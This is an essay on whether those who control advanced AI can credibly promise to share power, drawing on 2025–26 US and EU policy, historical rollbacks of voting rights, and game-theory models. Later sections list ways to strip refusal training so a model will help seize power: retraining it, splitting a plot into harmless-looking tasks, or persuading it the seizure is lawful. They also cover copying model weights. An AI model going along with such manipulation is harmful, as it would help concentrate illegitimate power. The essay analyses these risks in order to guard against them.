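The United States has mostly offered other countries access to AI. In May 2025 it agreed with the United Arab Emirates on a huge data centre campus in Abu Dhabi, using American chips, and the Emirates promised to invest in American data centres in return. That July, President Donald Trump ordered a programme to export packages of American chips, models and software to allies. One stated aim was to keep them from depending on technology from America's adversaries. These countries still don't control their supply of AI, because the American government can later refuse export licences.

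The US government has refused to give international bodies binding control over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts to put AI under centralised global governance. American officials argue that such bodies would slow innovation and might give authoritarian governments more influence. The concern about innovation would apply to almost any outside control, but a body made up of democracies could address the concern about authoritarian influence.

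More than 10,000 people and organisations commented on the US government's 2025 AI Action Plan, but officials were free to ignore the comments. Americans also elect Congress, which could pass binding rules. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) describes three major proposals to regulate the most advanced AI. Congress had passed none of them as of early December 2026.

Other transfers of control in 2026 were involuntary. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The department let them return on 1 July. Anthropic was obeying an order, so the withdrawal is not evidence that it was willing to share power.

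OpenAI's decision to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 is harder to classify, because the government requested it rather than ordering it. An executive order that June also called for companies to show the government their best models up to 30 days before release, and described this as voluntary. But a company that knows officials can block its products has good reason to agree. European law is more explicit. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to restrict general-purpose AI models' access to the EU market and fine their developers, The Next Web reported that month.

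These controls prevent companies from deciding everything alone, but they give power to officials, and the public gains power only to the extent that it can influence those officials. In early November, according to The Information, the Trump administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Voters cannot easily judge the framework without seeing its rules.

### Which explanations fit the record

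OpenAI's restructuring is the clearest case in which fear was the motive. The company proposed to end its nonprofit's control, but kept it after officials with the power to challenge the plan intervened. The officials then demanded written commitments and regular meetings with the company, much as the crowd in the threat explanation insists on a vote instead of a payment. Facebook also gave way under pressure in 2009, but the turnout threshold meant it gave up very little power. Its users also had no similar way to enforce the concession, and most of them soon stopped paying attention.

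There is less evidence that companies must offer power to attract investment. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales, although the buyers received little or no voting power. Seven technology companies paid $26 billion of that for shares with no general vote. Some of them also supply Anthropic and have contracts that set when it can draw on their financing and what happens if it does not pay rent. Investors with strong bargaining power seem to have wanted profits and enforceable contracts more than a say in how Anthropic builds AI.

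Anthropic and OpenAI are more open to limits that also bind their competitors. Anthropic wants any slowdown to cover the industry, and OpenAI supports mandatory federal evaluations. This fits the public-goods explanation, since each company might gain from shared safety rules but would fall too far behind if it followed them alone. The position is also convenient for the companies, because one that will accept only universal rules can carry on as before until they exist.

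Rivalry best explains the American export deals, which offer allies technology to keep them away from China. It may also partly explain why AI companies offer free access, since each user a company attracts is one its competitors may lose.

Anthropic's trust could be a concession from strength. Like a ruling party that expects to win a fair election, the founders gave power to people they had reason to think would usually agree with them, and gained a claim to be more trustworthy than an ordinary company. But they created the trust in 2023, when Anthropic was far smaller and nobody was forcing them to limit their control. That makes goodwill, or doubt about their own future judgment, a more plausible motive than if they had waited until the company was under attack. The founders' 50.1 percent vote makes those motives less plausible, because they added it when control of the company had become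 much more valuable.

The founders' charitable pledges look most like goodwill, but a founder who gave away 80 percent would still have more than $4 billion at the November share price and would lose no influence over the company. The political scientist Sarah Kreps told the Associated Press that the real test of Anthropic's mission will come if the public benefit becomes costly. For both companies, the best test of power-sharing would be a decision by outsiders to block a profitable model that management wanted to release. The public might not hear about such a decision because, as the law professor Ellen Aprill told Stokel-Walker, these companies do not have to disclose much about how they govern themselves.

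## Whether a promise to share power can be made to last

When Anthropic dropped its commitment to unilaterally pause development, no outsider could hold the company to it. Economists call this a commitment problem. A promise is hard to believe if whoever makes it will later be free to break it.

A controller with no scruples keeps a promise only if

chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from breaking the promise

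Suppose an outside board blocks a model that would earn a company $10 billion, and defying the board carries a 50 percent chance of a $30 billion penalty. The expected penalty is $15 billion, so the company obeys. If the next model would earn $100 billion and the penalty stays the same, the company does better by defying the board.

### Why the problem is worse for AI than for the vote

The threat explanation depends on the assumption that the elite can never take the vote back. Acemoglu and Robinson accept in a footnote that coups happen, but argue that once new voters have political parties, excluding them again is difficult.

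That was a reasonable assumption for Britain, where the new voters had other protections besides the vote. Employers still needed workers, and two world wars required millions of soldiers. People who make a deal with an AI controller may lose their leverage soon afterwards, and the deal would then have to hold without it.

Cheating on an AI deal is also harder to detect than cheating on voting rights. People in a town can see when officials turn voters away from the polls, but outsiders may not know that a company has trained a stronger model than it admits. A single breach could also be decisive. A government that cancels an election still has to rule people who resent it, whereas a controller that used AI to seize power might win before anyone could respond.

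### When countries took the vote back

France gave the vote to nearly all adult men after the revolution of 1848, and about 9.4 million registered. Two years later the conservative majority in the National Assembly set out to take it away from many of them. The Spectator reported in May 1850 that a bill for this purpose required three years' residence, proved by tax receipts, and excluded men convicted of rebellion, vagrancy and several other offences. Many town workers moved too often to meet the residence rule. The magazine thought the aim was to disenfranchise Republicans.

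The law passed on 31 May. According to Girollet's *La délimitation de la citoyenneté en Côte-d'Or*, it excluded 30 percent of the electorate, or about 2.8 million men, and 60 percent of voters in Paris. In the mostly rural area that Girollet studied, the figure was at most about 15 percent, though the local records are unreliable.

General Cavaignac, who had himself put down a workers' uprising in 1848, told the Assembly that the constitution gave the vote to every Frenchman over 21 with full civil rights, but the majority still passed the bill restricting it. Three weeks later, Engels wrote in *Letters From France* that Paris had not revolted and that working people were again "without votes, without muskets".

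President Louis-Napoleon Bonaparte restored the vote to French men in December 1851, when he overthrew the Assembly, but it no longer let them choose who governed. He then asked them to approve his rule in a referendum for which the authorities printed only "yes" ballots, and 92 percent did.

The largest American reversal lasted much longer. Bateman describes in *Disenfranchising Democracy* how southern states took the vote away from Black men who had been voting for about thirty years after the Civil War. The Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids states to deny the vote because of race, remained in force throughout. But the federal government had stopped using troops to protect Black voters, and the states got around the amendment with poll taxes and literacy tests.

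Bateman argues that a coalition can give some people the vote and take it from others as part of the same effort to keep itself in power. In the early nineteenth century, the American politicians most eager to give poor white men the vote were often also the most eager to take it from free Black men.

Taking the vote away from new voters is usually harder when they have parties to defend them. *Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) finds that once poorer people had the vote, different parties organised them. This probably protected them, because each party would have lost supporters if they were excluded. In France and the American South, the excluded voters had mostly supported one side, so the other side gained by removing them.

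Courts can block an attempt to take back shared power if judges do not depend on the government for their jobs, and armies can block it if soldiers refuse to act against voters like themselves. Habit also helps, because people resent losing what they have always had. But French men had voted for only two years before many of them lost the vote, and Black southerners lost it even after thirty years of voting, when the other protections failed.

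### How rulers make promises believable

Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, considers a leader who needs supporters to win power but can do without most of them afterwards. In the model, the ruler of an island collects a steady income and must defeat challengers who arrive at random. Captains do the fighting and expect pay if their side wins. If the ruler has *n* captains and the challenger has *m*, the ruler's chance of winning is

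*n*<sup>*s*</sup> / (*n*<sup>*s*</sup> + *m*<sup>*s*</sup>)

where *s* measures how much a larger force helps.

In Myerson's numerical example, the island yields 90 a year and a challenger arrives about every five years. Each side has 30 captains, so each has an even chance of winning. A captain will fight for 2.5 a year, which costs the ruler 75 a year for all 30 and leaves 15. The figures below give the value of all the ruler's future income just after a victory, with later years counting for less.

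| What the captains can do if cheated | Ruler keeps paying | Ruler stops paying |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to fight the next challenger | 100 | 360 |
| Depose the ruler at once | 100 | 0 |

If the captains can punish a broken promise only by staying away from the next battle, the ruler does best by keeping the whole 90 until a challenger comes. The captains foresee this, so nobody fights for such a leader. If they can depose the ruler at once, the ruler gains nothing by cheating, so they can believe the promise. Before the first battle, a leader can expect 50 from accepting this check and nothing from refusing it.

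The captains also need a place to share what they know, or the ruler could cheat them one at a time. Myerson sees this as the original purpose of a royal court, where courtiers could take even one member's unexplained absence as a warning.

The bargain protects only the people who help the leader win. The other islanders pay the taxes and get no say. A group of captains who shared the income equally would also limit their number, to 18 instead of 30 in the example, because each newcomer would take a full share.

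Boix and Svolik (2013), in *The foundations of limited authoritarian government*, argue that parties, legislatures and advisory councils help a dictator and his allies share power. Much of what a dictatorship does is secret, and these institutions let the allies check whether the dictator is keeping to the deal. But they work only while the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. If the dictator becomes too strong for that, the institutions may go on meeting but no longer constrain him.

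Meng argues in *Accessing the State* that institutions constrain a ruler only if they give other elites access to the state, which makes those elites potential challengers. By this standard, an ally who commands troops or controls a budget is better protected than one who only sits on a council.

A written promise that no outside power can enforce is therefore weak. Writing it down still helps people agree more quickly on what counts as breaking it and act together. In 2023, OpenAI's employees had something like the captains' power, but they used it to overrule the nonprofit's board and bring back Sam Altman. So supporters with real power may not use it to protect the public.

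### Devices for binding an AI controller

The main proposals differ in how much they depend on courts, on technology or on rival powers.

| Device | Who could undo it | What they would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Trust or charter | Founders, directors or shareholders with enough votes, or lawmakers | Lawsuits, staff and public trust |
| Widely held voting shares | A buyer who collects enough shares, or a government that seizes the company | The purchase price, or future investment |
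| Profit-sharing contract | The company that owes the money | Damages, if a court can collect them |
| Split control of chips or model weights | Enough key-holders acting together, or a company that builds a replacement | The time and cost of rebuilding |
| Models that refuse to help seize power | Anyone who can retrain them | Very little, unless someone notices |
| Treaty enforced with AI | A state that gets far enough ahead, or whoever captures the enforcing AI | Whatever the other side or the enforcer can still take away |

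**Trusts and charters.** A charter gives a promise legal force, but somebody must be willing and able to go to court to enforce it. OpenAI's nonprofit kept part of its control because two state attorneys general could challenge the company's plans. Officials with other priorities might have allowed them.

It also matters who picks the trustees. *Credible Power Sharing and the Longevity of Authoritarian Rule* observes that courts and legislatures under a dictator respond to those who appoint them. It suggests that the dictator hand control of appointments to a separate organisation, such as a political party. An AI company could similarly let several universities, unions and governments each appoint a trustee, so that its founders could not fill the trust with friends.

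Even independent trustees cannot enforce their orders themselves. If managers ignored an order to withdraw a model, the trustees would have to ask a court for help, and the court might have to send the police. This could work against a company, but it would be much less useful against a government that controlled both the AI and the police.

A company could give every adult in a country one voting share so that no small group controlled it, but people might sell their shares. Forethought describes how the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of national wealth in the 1990s. Most people were struggling with very high inflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for very little, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich.

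Votes that nobody could sell would prevent this. But managers might still move the best models to a new company in which the public had no shares, unless such transfers required a public vote. Millions of small shareholders would also struggle to organise, as Facebook's users did.

In 2020, Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a contract in which an AI company would promise to give away a large part of any extraordinary profits it later made. A company might sign because it thinks such profits are unlikely, and because the promise costs nothing unless it makes them.

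A company would be most tempted to break a profit-sharing contract when it owed the most. Suppose a company owes half of all profits above 1 percent of world output. If world output is $100 trillion and the company earns $5 trillion, it owes $2 trillion that year. To avoid paying, it could spend a small part of that on lawyers and lobbying, reduce its reported profit by building more data centres, or earn the money through a related company that never signed.

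The beneficiaries would need a right to inspect the accounts and a court strong enough to enforce payment. Forethought points out that an independent party cannot hold the money as security because the money does not exist yet. Courts in most common-law countries, such as Britain and the United States, generally refuse to let people sign away income from contracts nobody has made yet. A company that promises part of its own profits may avoid that rule, but a promise to give money for nothing in return is often not a binding contract. Even if the company paid in full, it would be sharing benefits rather than power.

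A company could split control of a model by encrypting its weights (its trained parameters) and dividing the key among several holders. If three of five holders must agree, any three can unlock the model or keep it locked. If all five must agree, each has a veto, but losing one share of the key could make the model unusable.

Requiring key holders to unlock the model comes closest to what Myerson, like Boix and Svolik, thinks a ruler's allies need, because the holders could stop the controller without asking a court. It works only if nobody keeps a secret copy, and engineers with access to the computers running the unlocked model may be able to copy its weights. The company could also train another model, so the keys protect the deal only while a replacement is slow and expensive to build.

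A chip supplier keeps its leverage over those who control advanced AI for longer if they need a steady supply. Once it has delivered the chips, it has less leverage, unless they stop working when it refuses to renew a licence. The ability to disable chips this way would also give the supplier, or its government, a great deal of power over everyone else.

Some coups have failed because soldiers refused orders, and developers could train AI models to do the same. Anthropic, for example, asks its Claude models in their published constitution not to help with illegitimate seizures of power, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

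Whoever can train a model to refuse to help seize power can usually train it to obey. Retraining costs far less than building the model, and a developer might secretly keep a version without the restriction. Someone could also divide a plot into small tasks that each look harmless, or persuade the model that the seizure is lawful. Refusal would be harder to remove if outside inspectors could check each version before it ran, or if retraining required the consent of several key-holders.

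Rival powers could sign a treaty, enforced with AI, to grow at the same pace so that neither gets far enough ahead to take control of everything. Forethought thinks this could last if each side can see what the other is doing, cares enough about the future, and cannot win by cheating once.

Suppose each side gets 50 a year from a deal. Cheating brings 100 in the first year and then 20 a year, because the other side retaliates. If each year's income counts for 90 percent as much as the previous year's, keeping the deal is worth 500 and cheating is worth 280. But cheating might instead bring a decisive victory that yields 100 a year forever, which is worth 1,000 after the same discounting. Each side then does better by cheating if it thinks the chance of victory is above about 31 percent. If retaliation left a cheater who failed to win with nothing after the first year, this threshold would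 rise only to about 44 percent. Harsher punishment therefore helps much less than making a decisive victory unlikely.

The United States and the Soviet Union tried to make a balance of power last with their 1972 treaty on missile defence. Both sides limited their defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons and had less to gain by attacking. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew to build more defences after giving the required six months' notice.

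AI could provide stronger ways to enforce a promise. Each country could hand some decisions to an AI system that would retaliate against cheating even after the country's leaders had lost any reason to, or that would damage the country's own assets if its leaders broke the deal. The other country would have to inspect that system and be sure it would act. A hidden instruction to stand down would make the promise worthless, and the system could start a conflict if it mistook an accident for cheating.

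The two countries could instead build an enforcer together, with its own AI-controlled forces. In the past, such an enforcer would have been the most valuable thing in the world to capture. Forethought argues that jointly designed AI systems might resist tampering and be easy to check, and is more hopeful than not that some mixture of these methods would work. That seems optimistic, because a government would have to accept a force strong enough to defeat it and rely on technology nobody had tried in a real dispute. Countries could also merge some of their functions, though this is slower, as European states did with trade and competition policy, so that each loses more by leaving.

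Among these devices, divided technical control and mutual inspection seem the most promising, because other people can still act if the controller cheats. Trusts and contracts can work against companies as long as governments are stronger than the companies. Refusal training is useful mainly when combined with outside checks.

### The danger of binding too early

An enforcement mechanism strong enough to stop cheating could also stop people from correcting a mistake. Forethought considers this the main objection to making deals before advanced AI arrives. People would be giving up enormous future resources before they understood what those resources could do, like a child signing a lifelong contract. If they later realised this, they would have a legitimate complaint that they wouldn't have if they had understood the risk and lost.

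Early deals could also favour wealthy and well-connected people, who may understand the value of future claims before everyone else.

The argument against waiting until everyone is wiser is that some deals have to be made early. In a race between rival powers, both sides can gain from a deal while the outcome is uncertain, but that shared gain disappears as the outcome becomes clear. Waiting could therefore leave the decision to the winner alone.

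To reduce the damage from a bad deal, Forethought suggests that society could cap the share of future resources that anyone may promise away, at perhaps 10 percent. It also suggests that an independent judge, possibly an AI system both sides had tested, could cancel a deal if one side had seriously misjudged it given what was known at the time.

The parties could also agree to reopen the terms later. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 allowed a review after 30 years, partly because the signatories did not know how valuable the continent's resources would be. In an AI race, however, a country that has become much stronger by a fixed review date can demand better terms, so both countries may rush to get stronger before then.

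The objection is most serious when a deal fixes goals, such as what an AI system must value forever. A deal that gives several groups a lasting say over decisions leaves them free to change their minds about almost everything else. Its rules may still turn out to be bad, so the deal needs a way to amend them. But if the controller can amend them without anyone else's agreement, the deal no longer binds it. Amendments should require the consent of the people the deal protects, even if that sometimes leaves a bad rule in place.

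### What would settle the dispute

The best evidence that a promise to share power can last would be an arrangement that survived even though the party in control had the means to break it and would have gained by doing so. The Antarctic Treaty has lasted more than sixty years, but it does not meet this test, because no signatory has yet found anything in Antarctica that would make breaking it worthwhile.

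In July 1974 the US Supreme Court ordered President Richard Nixon to hand over secret recordings that were likely to end his career. Nixon commanded the armed forces and the court had no troops, but he obeyed and resigned about two weeks later. Congress could have removed him if he had refused, and he could not count on officials to help him resist. Someone who controlled advanced AI and no longer needed officials would have less reason to obey.

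A comparable case in AI would be a company whose outside key-holders refused to unlock a model worth $100 billion to it. The company would have the chips and staff to build a replacement, and the government would be unlikely to intervene. If the company accepted the refusal, and its later leaders accepted similar ones, the device would deserve a good deal of trust. Accepting a single refusal over a minor product would be much weaker evidence, because the company might comply only to improve its reputation.

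Researchers could find out which devices are easy to break before such a case arises. They could pay skilled teams to try to copy weights protected by a divided key, or to remove a model's refusals without the inspectors noticing. Any device the teams defeated would not be worth relying on. A controller might still defeat the others, having far more money and time than the testers and a much stronger reason to succeed.
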